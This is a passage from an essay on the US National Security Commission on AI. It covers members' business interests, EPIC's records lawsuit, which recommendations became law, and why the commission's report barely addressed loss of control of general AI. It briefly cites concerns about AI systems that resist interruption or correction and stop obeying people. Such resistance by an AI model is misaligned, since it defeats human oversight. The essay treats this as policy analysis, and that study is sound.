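The Pentagon was already an important customer. In 2017 Google won a $17 million contract under Project Maven, which used AI to search drone footage for possible targets. A much bigger program, JEDI, was to move the whole department to a single cloud at a cost of $10 billion. Microsoft won that contract in October 2019 over Amazon, its main rival for the work. Horvitz of Microsoft and Jassy of Amazon were both commissioners at the time.

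Most of the reporting concerns Schmidt. In January 2021 the journalist Jonathan Guyer reported in The American Prospect that Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, a startup that makes AI software for the military, a month after Schmidt left Alphabet in June 2019. Rebellion raised $63 million that year, and Schmidt joined its board. Its founders promised investors an "unconstrained" version of Project Maven, over which a dozen Google employees had resigned in protest. In November 2020 Rebellion won a contract to build a data-sharing network for the Air Force.

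Guyer also reported that Schmidt had put millions of dollars into more than half a dozen national-security startups. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cited another news outlet's count of at least 57 AI investments by Schmidt's funds and other funds in which he had a stake. That figure is weak evidence of his motives as chair, because it includes investments by funds that other people may have managed and does not separate investments made during his term from later ones.

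For part of this time, Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, a post he held from 2016 to 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Rebellion's website linked his photograph to his profile on that board instead of giving a biography. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates large technology companies, mentioned reports that his suggestions of technologies and vendors to the Pentagon had worried at least one government ethics official. He made those suggestions in his work for the board, not for the commission.

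### The investment in China

In April 2024 the watchdog published its investigation *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Tax filings show that in 2019 a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse had invested in many AI companies, including Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. In 2021 the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" and an example of what the West faced.

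The watchdog also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff whom Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be happy to help. Schmidt went to China that November and met at least two investors in Chinese AI, Kai-Fu Lee and Neil Shen. The emails don't show what advice the staff gave. They mention further tasks, such as a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing, but the government blacked out the recipients' names.

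The investment exposes Schmidt to a charge of hypocrisy, but it is poor evidence that money shaped the report. Hillhouse would profit if Chinese AI companies grew, whereas the commission wanted to slow China's chip industry and keep the United States ahead of China in AI. According to a Chinese summary of one meeting on the trip, Schmidt said the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and allow it to develop AI. An investor in Hillhouse had reason to hope for that, but the export controls the commission recommended would make it harder for China to develop AI.

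### The rules and the replies

Schmidt and many others at the commission were special government employees, who may keep their private jobs while they advise the government. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, cited two Justice Department rules that barred them from asking subordinates to spend official time on anything but official duties and from using public office for private gain. It wrote that the China request "could run afoul" of these rules. That wording is fair, because the request came from Schmidt's private employee and nobody outside the commission knows how much official time the staff spent on it.

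A separate criminal law bars federal employees, including special government employees, from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or qualify for an exemption. Choosing the winner of a contract counts as a particular matter, but advising every agency to use more AI usually does not, because that advice affects too many different people and companies. A recommendation to subsidize one industry, such as chipmaking, is more likely to count. A member could therefore gain a good deal from the commission's general advice without breaking this law.

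Members had to report their finances to the government. Guyer found that most of their disclosure forms were 7 to 11 pages long, while Schmidt's was 38. The length reflects how many interests he disclosed. But EPIC complained that the government withheld his entire form when the group requested the commission's records. Only officials could therefore check his investments against his work on the commission.

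Schmidt declined to speak to Guyer. Work replied that the members watched for conflicts together and kept their conversations from veering into "improper discussions of particular commercial interests". Guyer also asked why the commission used Gmail and published its reports on Google Drive. A spokesperson answered that the staff had chosen Google's products without input from Schmidt. In 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, declined to comment on the China investigation, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

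Schmidt had joked about the problem at the commission's first public event, in November 2019. Sitting beside a senior Google official and the general who had run Project Maven, he said, "I work with and for both of them." The remark also suggests that his break with Google five months earlier was incomplete. He then asked the two men to explain how Maven had succeeded. Guyer thought Schmidt was in effect advertising Google's services at a government event.

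Work's answer deals with favoritism toward one company, but not with interests the companies shared. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle competed for the same contracts, so a member from one company had reason to object if another member tried to steer the report toward a rival. None of them had a commercial reason to object to a bigger federal budget for AI. Outsiders could not check how the members handled this shared interest because the commission met in private for more than a year.

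### The fight over open records

EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers in February 2019, before the members had met. It asked the commission in September, and on 27 September, still without the records, it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing government records. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request.

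Judge Trevor McFadden refused in October to order the records' immediate release, but on 3 December 2019 he ruled that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The government had argued that the commission was not an "agency" under that law, although Congress had called it an establishment in the executive branch. According to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019), McFadden said the government's invitation not to read the law literally was like "a stranger offering candy to a child".

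The government then argued that a body subject to the records law could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He pointed out that in the act that created the AI commission, Congress had exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from both laws, but not the AI commission. He dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, on administrative procedure, because the commission could give advice but not make binding decisions.

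The commission had to open its meetings from then on, but its members had already held at least five full meetings in private and published their interim report and a first set of recommendations. EPIC and the government settled in July 2021, and Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) quoted EPIC calling its case "a great success".

### What the records revealed

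The commission released records to EPIC in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. The most disputed document is NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a set of slides from May of that year about how Chinese technology companies make money. The slides present state surveillance as an anchor customer (a large early buyer whose orders help an industry grow) for companies that make machine-vision software.

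EPIC noticed that the same material described the results of China's AI use as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. In business slang, a killer application is the use that leads people to adopt a technology widely, so the phrase may only describe the Chinese market. It is harder to read as neutral another line that calls streets "carpeted with cameras" good infrastructure for smart cities. The writer Naomi Klein made a broader accusation, reported by The Intercept (2020), that governments and technology companies were using the pandemic to advance a future in which they could track people's every move.

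The members criticized Chinese surveillance, did not recommend copying China's cameras, and proposed safeguards for American agencies, so the slides are weak evidence that the commission wanted mass surveillance at home. The idea of the state as an anchor customer resembles the report's advice to the Pentagon, since large government orders would help American AI companies grow too. But the commission gave military reasons for that advice, and a briefing about China's market cannot show whether military or commercial reasons mattered more to the members.

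Schmidt's emails, published by EPIC (2021), are better evidence of how he used his position. They include his comments of 3 August 2019 on the staff's draft "beliefs document", which fed into the interim report. He asked the staff to discuss Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking and the importance of specialized AI chips, and thought the US needed a disaster plan in case its foreign chip supply stopped. He wanted them to mention that terrorists might use generative AI. Whenever they discussed AI's risks and the problem of trust, he wanted them to add that people would have to supervise the systems. He also objected to a claim that companies' applied research was growing at the expense of basic research, arguing that both were accelerating.

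That objection favored the technology industry, whereas a rule that people must supervise AI would make it less attractive to buyers who hoped to save on staff. Of Schmidt's edits, the request about chips most closely matches the final report, which has a chapter on chips. In *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, the Tech Transparency Project later claimed that federal chip subsidies could benefit companies in his investment network. But his email mentions only American dependence on Taiwan, which worried many people who owned no shares in chipmakers.

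In September Schmidt asked for two additions to the commission's talking points, on rethinking intelligence work and military strategy for the age of AI. Bajraktari passed them to the staff the same day and said he thought both were good. The chair could evidently get ideas into the commission's papers easily. The released emails from these months do not show him asking the staff to add or remove anything about general AI.

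Another exchange, in the first batch of records, looks more suspicious. The emails were about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticized the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Large technology companies had an interest in discouraging a similar American law. But the commission redacted the names of the people who wrote the emails, so readers cannot tell whether an executive, a researcher or a staff member was behind the criticism.

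### Who would have gained?

The public evidence, such as disclosure forms that list shares in a company, establishes that members had many business interests. To establish a conflict under the law, an investigator would have to connect those shares to a specific matter the member worked on. Neither Guyer nor the Tech Transparency Project's report on China cited an official finding that a member broke the law. To prove that an interest changed the commission's report, a critic would need a draft, an edit and some reason to think the member would not have asked for the edit without the interest. The released records do not provide that proof.

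Comparing the recommendations with the members' interests is a less direct test, but it covers the whole report.

| Recommendation | Members' companies or investments that might gain | Reason to doubt a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared digital infrastructure for the Pentagon, including cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Military AI needs computing power and shared data |
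| Faster military purchasing | Startups such as Rebellion, as well as the cloud companies | Pentagon officials had complained of slow purchasing too |
| Much more federal AI research | Companies that hire the researchers or rent them computers | Universities and rival companies would gain as well |
| About $35 billion for chipmaking | Chip investors, and cloud companies that need a steady supply | A blockade of Taiwan would hurt the whole economy |
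| Wider access to computing for universities | Cloud companies, if the government rented from them | It would help academics compete with company laboratories |
| More green cards for scientists and engineers | Most technology employers | Universities and competitors would hire them too |
| Audits and risk assessments of government AI | None clearly | They would make selling AI to agencies slower and costlier |
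| Controls on exports to China | None clearly | They would cost American suppliers sales |

The recommendations in the top half of the table fit the charge well. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Guyer that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to want agencies to adopt AI aggressively. The cloud companies had financial incentives too, since their revenue would grow if the Pentagon followed the commission's advice. The export controls and the audits fit the charge badly. The proposals on universities and immigration would spread their benefits so widely that a company seeking an advantage would have had more reason to ask for something else.

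Even the proposals in the top half can be explained without the members' business interests. Congress had asked the commission how to advance AI for national security, and answers to that question will usually include money, computers and faster purchasing. Members who did not work for a company selling AI, such as Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Griffiths of Dakota State University, approved the report along with the executives. Horvitz had stayed out of the work on the government's relations with the private sector, so at least one member from a large company took the appearance of a conflict seriously.

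Business interests may have had more effect through the choice of members. Politicians looking for experts on AI picked many people who had built careers and fortunes on it. Such people are likely to believe sincerely that the government should use more AI, so a commission made up largely of them would recommend that even if no member changed the report for profit. An ethics form would not reveal this bias. Appointing more people who had studied AI's failures, or who had no stake in selling it, might have reduced it.

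### Does commercial interest explain the treatment of general AI?

If commercial interest explains the thin treatment of general AI, the members presumably feared regulation. A chapter on systems that people cannot control might have led Congress to ask whether companies should have to prove their models safe, or stop building some of them. The members proposed neither requirement. EPIC listed safeguards that the report recommended for federal agencies, including risk assessments and an independent auditor, but objected that the report proposed no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact. The plan would have required agencies to use AI more carefully but let companies go on developing it as before.

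Schmidt's later remarks fit the explanation too. According to the Tech Transparency Project, he suggested in December 2021, nine months after the report, waiting "until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI. In 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in developing new generative models because he thought it would benefit China. That May, Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that he thought the government should leave the rules to large technology companies. One would expect these views both from an investor in AI and from someone who sincerely feared losing to China, so we cannot tell from them which motive he had.

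A bigger problem with the explanation is that companies also gain when people believe their technology is very important. Investors can take a warning that general AI might become too powerful to control as a sign that it will be very powerful, and a rule requiring expensive safety tests could keep out smaller competitors. Google, which owned DeepMind, and Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, both had people on the commission. DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed to build general AI, so Google and Microsoft might have wanted the commission to treat it as close and important, and to ask for money to build it. The January draft did urge the country to work toward general AI, but it said breakthroughs were decades away and requested no money for that work.

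The theory that business interests shaped the recommendations is hard to test against a single paragraph, because it predicts both silence and hype. The changes to the paragraph between January and March are more informative. Fear of regulation would have given the members a reason to leave it alone or make it blander, but they added the warning about new risks and the call for work on alignment. The appendix is also evidence against the theory, because Horvitz, a Microsoft executive, helped write the passages on badly chosen goals that come closest to discussing loss of control.

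People with no AI products to sell, such as the scholars on Stanford's AI100 panel, also overlooked the danger of losing control of AI. In its account of the final report, EPIC complained about the lack of binding limits and of a ban on autonomous weapons, but did not mention loss of control. Commercial interest may help explain why the commission proposed no rules for companies, but it does less to explain why so few people in 2021 thought that a report on AI and national security should discuss machines that resist correction.

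The drafts from early 2021 would be better evidence than any of this, since they might show who asked for the sentences on alignment and whether anyone tried to weaken them. The commission sent EPIC its last batch of records, mostly older emails from Schmidt and Catz, on 26 February 2021, three days before the members approved the final report.

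## Why was the risk from general AI left out?

The commission's members gave the risk from general AI so little space mainly because they thought general AI was a long way off and saw their job as keeping the United States ahead of China. Their writing supports both reasons, but neither is a full explanation by itself. In 2016 White House officials also expected general AI to take decades, yet they wrote that it might lead to human extinction. In September 2021 the British government, which also wanted to lead in AI, mentioned the risk in its national strategy.

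In the January 2021 draft, the members named no danger from general AI. By the March text, they mentioned new risks and alignment but offered no plan. A good explanation has to account for both, and nobody from the commission appears to have explained these choices in public. The table ranks five explanations from best to worst supported. It leaves out the members' business interests because they help explain the lack of rules for companies more than the lack of attention to loss of control.

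| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members thought general AI was remote | A short passage and no plan | Their own statements |
| Members took their mission to be national advantage | Little on subjects that do not help the country compete | Their letters and later recollections |
| A contest between states has no place for a danger without an enemy | General AI appears as a prize, and rivals as the danger | Inference from the text |
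| Fifteen people had to agree | Vague wording and no dissent | Voting records, but only inference about general AI |
| Staff feared losing credibility | Silence even from people who were worried | Inference only |

### General AI seemed far away

The members gave this reason themselves in 2019, when they set general AI aside "in the near term", and again in the January draft, with the words "decades away". Schmidt reasoned similarly two years after the report, at an event that his Special Competitive Studies Project held with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. In the transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), he said he had chosen to work on extreme risk, which he defined as harm to more than 10,000 people, and on existential risk. He thought AI might one day be such a danger, but "It's not today." He was answering a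 question about regulation, so his remark shows how he treats distant dangers but doesn't explain why the commission wrote what it did.

If the members thought general AI was decades away, that probably explains why they gave it one paragraph and no budget. It doesn't explain why the paragraph is one-sided, since the benefits would have been as far off as the dangers. In January the members still urged the country to work toward general AI and predicted that it would have an enormous impact, but they did not mention what could go wrong.

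### What the White House wrote in 2016

The Obama administration's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a good test because it expresses the same view of timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, reprints the main passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The officials accepted what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades." They then explained an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the worst version, they wrote, this could leave "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." They also described a more hopeful view, common among researchers, in which AI systems work safely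 as people's assistants and teammates.

They concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", a line that Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted when the report came out. They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

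This argument might also explain the commission's choice. If ordinary safety work is the right preparation for general AI, the commission didn't need another chapter, because it already had one on testing and an appendix on badly chosen goals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had once led, made a similar point to the White House in 2016. It called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and argued that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Horvitz's work on the appendix is consistent with that view, but the link is an inference, since the members never gave this as their reason.

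The argument is sound for much safety research, but weaker for choices that depend on whether general AI is coming, such as whether to build it and what should make a developer stop. The White House officials partly allowed for this by suggesting that a government could watch for general AI through repeated surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments, and the study of trends in publications and patents. Researchers had also told them what milestones to look for, such as a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, or one method that could do work that had previously needed several. The commission's members called for monitoring but named no such signs.

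The White House science office had also asked about the subject in 2016. It held four workshops, one of them on safety and control, and received public comments from more than 120 people and organizations. Bostrom proposed four research topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system that would earn more reward by resisting them. According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the first two workshops wanted the government to put short-term problems ahead of general AI. The officials agreed with these priorities but still described the long-term danger.

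They also had reason to mention it because, they noted, influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to these fears. President Obama discussed the subject in a magazine interview that autumn. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", but he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. His approach suggests a division of labor in which science officials think about distant dangers and security officials think about present ones. The commission was a security body, so its members may have made the same division without discussing it.

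### What Britain wrote in 2021

British ministers did not divide the work that way. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* came out on 22 September 2021, less than seven months after the commission's final report, and includes a section called "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". The ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for Britain and the world. This wording is much closer to loss of control than the commission's general mention of new risks.

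The ministers also promised that the Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, and that the government would follow progress in AI more precisely and quickly. Central government would work with the security services and other national security bodies to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". These promises were modest, but they made a named office responsible for assessing the danger, which the commission's members had not done.

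Changes in the technology can't explain why the British government named the danger and the American one barely did. GPT-3 was already more than six months old when the commission published its draft, and nothing released between March and September 2021 came close to general AI. A belief that general AI was remote might still explain some of the difference, if British officials gave more weight to a small chance of disaster.

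National ambition can't explain the difference either, since the British strategy opens with a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". The University of Birmingham traced the strategy to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry and a 2021 roadmap that argued for cementing the country's position as a global leader. Neither aim would obviously lead to a warning about general AI, and it is unclear who proposed the sentence. British officials could consult specialists at Oxford and Cambridge, but the commission also had access to such specialists, including Matheny.

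The comparison has limits. The British strategy covered the whole economy, so it could discuss general AI without linking it to defense. It also set out a government's policy, whereas the commission was trying to persuade a government to adopt one.

### A mission to keep ahead

At the 2023 event, Bajraktari recalled two reasons why Congress had created the commission: technology leaders saw a powerful technology coming that Washington was not organized to compete in, and China was well organized, well funded and had a clear strategy. If the members saw their mission as helping the country compete, they would probably have concentrated on subjects that served that goal and passed quickly over the rest. Most of the final report fits this explanation, and Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt, also concluded that rivalry had "animated much of" it.

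The law's wording explains less of the omission, since its clause on the evolution of AI could cover general AI. In the preface to the final report, NSCAI listed "the future evolution of AI" but dropped the clause's words about mechanisms for managing it. The members knew the full wording. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had quoted the clause in a joint comment they sent them in September 2020, and had described devising such mechanisms as one of the commission's core duties.

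The members also published a series of papers on COVID-19 in 2020, although Congress had not asked them about pandemics. The law therefore did not stop them from studying general AI, and the explanation has to be how they understood their mission.

### A danger without an enemy

Rivalry may also have affected which dangers the members recognized. In a contest between states, people naturally think of danger as coming from a rival's actions or from rivals confronting each other. A general AI that escaped control, however, would threaten both sides, whichever one built it.

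Schmidt's emails, which the commission released to EPIC, give a small sample of the dangers he and his colleagues discussed. On 1 September 2019 he sent Work and Bajraktari an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about American experts who had proposed letting AI control nuclear weapons. Nine days later Bajraktari sent him a newspaper essay by Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's top lawyer, on how technology would change national security. Schmidt replied that it "surveys everything well". Gerstell had listed four main consequences:

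- technology would change faster than society could adapt;
- cyberconflict would never stop;
- data would give private companies enormous power;
- digital technology could weaken the legitimacy of government.

He also worried that autonomous weapons might make war more likely. None of his four points was about machines that people cannot control. The two emails show that Schmidt could consider a survey of future threats complete without general AI, though they aren't enough to establish what he thought about it.

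Bajraktari wrote in his letter at the front of the final report that the staff had heard concerns that AI, "like any technology", could create new challenges and make existing problems worse. The phrase suggests a view of AI as one more powerful tool, and someone with that view will look for dangers in how people use it, how well it works and who else has it. People who worry about loss of control think AI may be unlike any other technology, because a capable system could act against the people trying to correct it.

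But the commission also discussed some dangers that did not come from China or any other adversary. Chapter 7 of its report is about systems that fail, and another chapter covers civil liberties. In an interview about the report for CBS News' *Intelligence Matters*, Schmidt mentioned AI systems that discriminate as an obvious example of technology that conflicts with American values.

The remedies may have mattered more. Better testing makes a military stronger, so people who want to win have a reason to recommend it. The most direct remedies for a dangerous general AI would include building it more slowly, or agreeing with China that neither country will build it until both know how to control it, and these conflict with the aim of staying ahead. Rivalry did not rule out all cooperation, since the members proposed talks with China about escalation and nuclear weapons, but neither proposal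 required the United States to give up a lead. This explanation fits the text well, though no member is on record as reasoning this way.

A later commission shows what may happen when people still focus on rivalry with China but expect general AI sooner. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, made its top recommendation a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" general AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). Tegmark (2024), replying for the Future of Life Institute, called such a contest "a suicide race".

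The 2024 commission gave general AI far more attention than Schmidt's commission had, but presented it as something to acquire before China did. Schmidt's commission had also described general AI as a goal and not a danger in January 2021. How much attention a commission gives general AI may therefore depend on how soon its members expect it, and whether they treat it as a prize or a threat may depend partly on whether they believe the US is in a race. Two commissions are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the January paragraph was both short and one-sided.

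### What AI safety groups asked for

The groups most concerned about general AI did not press the commission hard on it. The 15-page comment from GCRI, FLI and CHAI makes 16 recommendations, mostly on arms races, testing, diplomacy and research funding. It mentions general AI in only one sentence, at the end of a recommendation about geopolitical forecasts. To support that sentence, the comment cites a 2018 magazine article by Henry Kissinger instead of technical research on controlling AI.

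The groups may have written little about general AI for tactical reasons, since commission members who thought it was decades away might have stopped reading a comment that began with extinction. They may also have thought that safety research and careful testing were the best preparation anyway. In either case, they gave the members no detailed proposal on general AI to reject. The members did have a stronger demand in their files, for a duty to terminate uncontrollable systems, but they did not adopt it.

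Some of the groups' other suggestions would have provided a way to monitor general AI. The commission had already proposed a panel of outside experts to brief security agencies each year on AI ethics and responsibility. The groups wanted the briefings twice a year and open to the public. They also asked the Pentagon to test for unlikely but catastrophic failures. Many people at the time saw the danger from general AI this way.

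The comment reached the commission more than three months before the January draft, in which the members still named no danger from general AI. Something else may have prompted the changes they made by March. The members published the draft for public comment, so a reader could have prompted the sentences on risk and alignment, but a commissioner or staff member could have done so too.

Outsiders could change the text, as arms-control experts did with the proposals on escalation that Klare described. Those experts had asked for specific measures, and a similarly specific request on general AI might have had a better chance than a single sentence about forecasts.

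### Agreement among 15 people

The need for agreement would have made the text blander. If one member wanted a chapter on loss of control and another thought the subject was science fiction, they might have settled on a few general words about new risks, much like those in the March text. The members also took a common position in public. When Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie appeared before Congress on 12 March 2021, they submitted *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) "on behalf of the full group of commissioners".

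But the need for consensus did not make the members avoid difficult subjects. They firmly opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, a much more public controversy than general AI. They also unanimously approved the March report, including its sentences on risk and alignment. At least by then, every member accepted a brief acknowledgment of danger, so the need for agreement does not explain well why the January draft had none. It might still explain why the March text contains so little detail.

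Showing that consensus kept general AI out would require evidence that a member asked for more on the subject and others refused. The government withheld some records that might contain such evidence. An NSCAI index shows that the commission blacked out the staff's "impressions, takeaways, and next steps" from a working group meeting on 28 June 2019 because they were part of its internal deliberations.

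### Credibility or results?

The last explanation is that the staff feared Congress and the Pentagon would stop taking them seriously if they included general AI. The fear would have been reasonable. When the White House asked for comments in 2016, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, replied that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce thought that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI was.

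Schmidt's first comment on the staff's draft "beliefs document" in August 2019 also suggests he worried about public attitudes. He quoted a friend who thought people in the West were increasingly reluctant to use advanced computing while people in China broadly supported it. That concern might have made him reluctant to add a frightening chapter on general AI, but he did not make that connection himself.

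By the time they finished, the members had little reason left to fear that discussing general AI would make them look foolish to Congress. They had cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2019, and Congress had since told its civilian advisory committee on AI to cover general AI. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) quotes that clause, which was part of the same defense act in which Congress adopted several of the commission's own recommendations.

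Insiders have described a more ordinary pressure, the wish to get things done. According to FDD's transcript of the 2023 event, Schmidt recalled asking a friend who had written a doctoral thesis on commissions why most of them failed. The friend answered that people write a very nice report, everyone admires it and nothing happens. Bajraktari's staff therefore drafted legislation that Congress could put into the annual defense act. Gerstell likewise complained to Northrop that the government keeps producing reports that "go on a shelf".

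People who want their recommendations to become law prefer problems that a law can fix. In 2021 it was easier to draft a bill on chip factories or green cards than one on controlling a machine that nobody had built. This preference may explain why the members did not try to solve the problem of control, but it does not explain why they offered no plan for monitoring, which the staff could have drafted in a few lines.

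## What did the report lead to, and did its authors change their view?

Congress enacted many of the commission's smaller proposals, especially on how the Pentagon hires people and buys technology, but turned down several of the most ambitious. Schmidt and Horvitz later spoke about catastrophic risk from AI much more openly than the commission had. By 2025 Schmidt was arguing that a rush to build superintelligence, even by the United States, could provoke sabotage or end in loss of control. American officials have also paid more attention to general AI since 2023, but most of them still treat it partly as a contest with China.

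### Which recommendations became law?

The commission's staff had drafted legislation for many proposals, and Congress used some of it in the annual defense acts. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that, by the commission's count, the act for fiscal 2021 contained more than 19 of its recommendations. These came from its earlier memoranda, because Congress finished that act two months before the final report came out. Defense Daily reported that Bajraktari then planned to spend about six months promoting the final report's proposals, starting with the "low-hanging fruit".

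The next act passed in December 2021. CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) found that the act authorized new investment in AI, created career paths for digital specialists, gave the Pentagon an officer to recruit them and set up a trial of faster purchasing. CNAS's analysts regretted that the act did not do more for research computing, and that there was little discussion of a Digital Service Academy, the commission's proposed university for training government technologists.

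A clause in the same act required the secretary of defense to report whether the Pentagon would carry out each recommendation in the final report, according to HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University. The clause is good evidence of influence because it mentions the commission by name, but it did not require the Pentagon to carry out any of the recommendations. Counting enacted recommendations can also mislead, because an order to write a report counts as much as a program worth billions.

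| Recommendation | Outcome | Evidence of the commission's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting officer for digital talent | Congress created the post in the act for fiscal 2022 | Strong |
| About $35 billion for chipmaking | Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives in 2022 | Mixed, because senators had proposed subsidies in June 2020 |
| Joint limits on chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls in 2023 | Mixed, because Washington was already pressing them |
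| Shared computing for AI researchers | A pilot program began in January 2024 | Mixed, because Stanford had campaigned for it too |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | Spending reached about a tenth of that in fiscal 2025 | Not adopted |
| Green cards for science doctorates | The House passed a version in 2022, but the final law omitted it | Not adopted |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | No president set it up | Not adopted |

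The commission's influence on chip subsidies is hard to separate from coincidence. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced their chip bill nine months before the final report, when Congress was already producing a lot of legislation about China. USCET (2022), which promotes education about US-China relations, counted 839 bills and resolutions that mentioned China in the 2021–2022 Congress, and some were bound to resemble something in such a long report. But the commission had been recommending chip measures since 2020, so the dates do not rule out its influence. It probably strengthened a campaign that others had begun.

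On export controls, the government went further than the commission had asked. The members had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a conference held by Schmidt's new organization. He rejected a lead of only "a couple of generations" and called for one as large as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan's appearance at the conference shows how close the commission's former staff remained to officials, but it doesn't establish which side influenced the other.

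Progress on testing was slower. Congress did not order the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses until the act for fiscal 2026. The first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold pointed out that "major" excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year and any system still in research or testing. The Pentagon might therefore not assess some of its most powerful systems, which may have few users.

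Congress has also watched autonomous weapons more closely than the commission thought necessary. The members had relied on a Pentagon directive whose current version lets the deputy secretary of defense waive senior officials' review of a weapon if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain it.

### The commission's successor

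Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project in October 2021, four days after the commission closed. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and much of the commission's staff moved with him. Work joined its board, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had put Schmidt on the commission. A Schmidt family foundation owns the project. Schmidt modeled it on a 1950s Rockefeller project that Henry Kissinger had directed.

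The project's stated aim is to help the United States win the technological and economic competition by 2030, and at first it stayed close to the commission's subjects. In its economic proposals, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) urged the government to update export controls and block investments that helped China weaken American security. In 2023 it published a report on generative AI, a memo on options for governing AI, and a method for identifying uses of AI with especially serious consequences. Its 2025 memo on general AI devoted far more space to the subject than the commission had, but kept the commission's advice to organize the country to win.

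### How Schmidt's view changed

Schmidt's warnings went further than the project's. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he called his concern about AI "existential", meaning that AI could harm or kill very many people. His examples were systems that discover unknown software flaws or new kinds of biology, so he was thinking mainly of what people might do with AI. At an Axios conference that November, he compared AI to the atomic bombs of 1945. He pointed out that countries took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a test ban, and thought they did not have that long with AI.

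By December 2024 he was talking about loss of control, telling ABC News that people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it could improve itself. In April 2025, at an event held by his own project, he described a belief common in San Francisco that general AI would arrive within three to five years. He added that self-improving computers might no longer have to listen to people.

These remarks are far from the "decades away" of the January 2021 draft, but Schmidt has not stuck to one position. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI. They thought nobody knew when general AI would arrive, and worried that China was gaining by using ordinary AI throughout its economy. Their argument was close to the commission's in 2021.

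The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later probably did more to change his mind than anything in the commission's work. Both came after the report, and his remarks changed within months. A business motive seems unlikely, since an investor in AI gains little by telling people they may need to unplug it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt set out his views most fully in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no country would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed.

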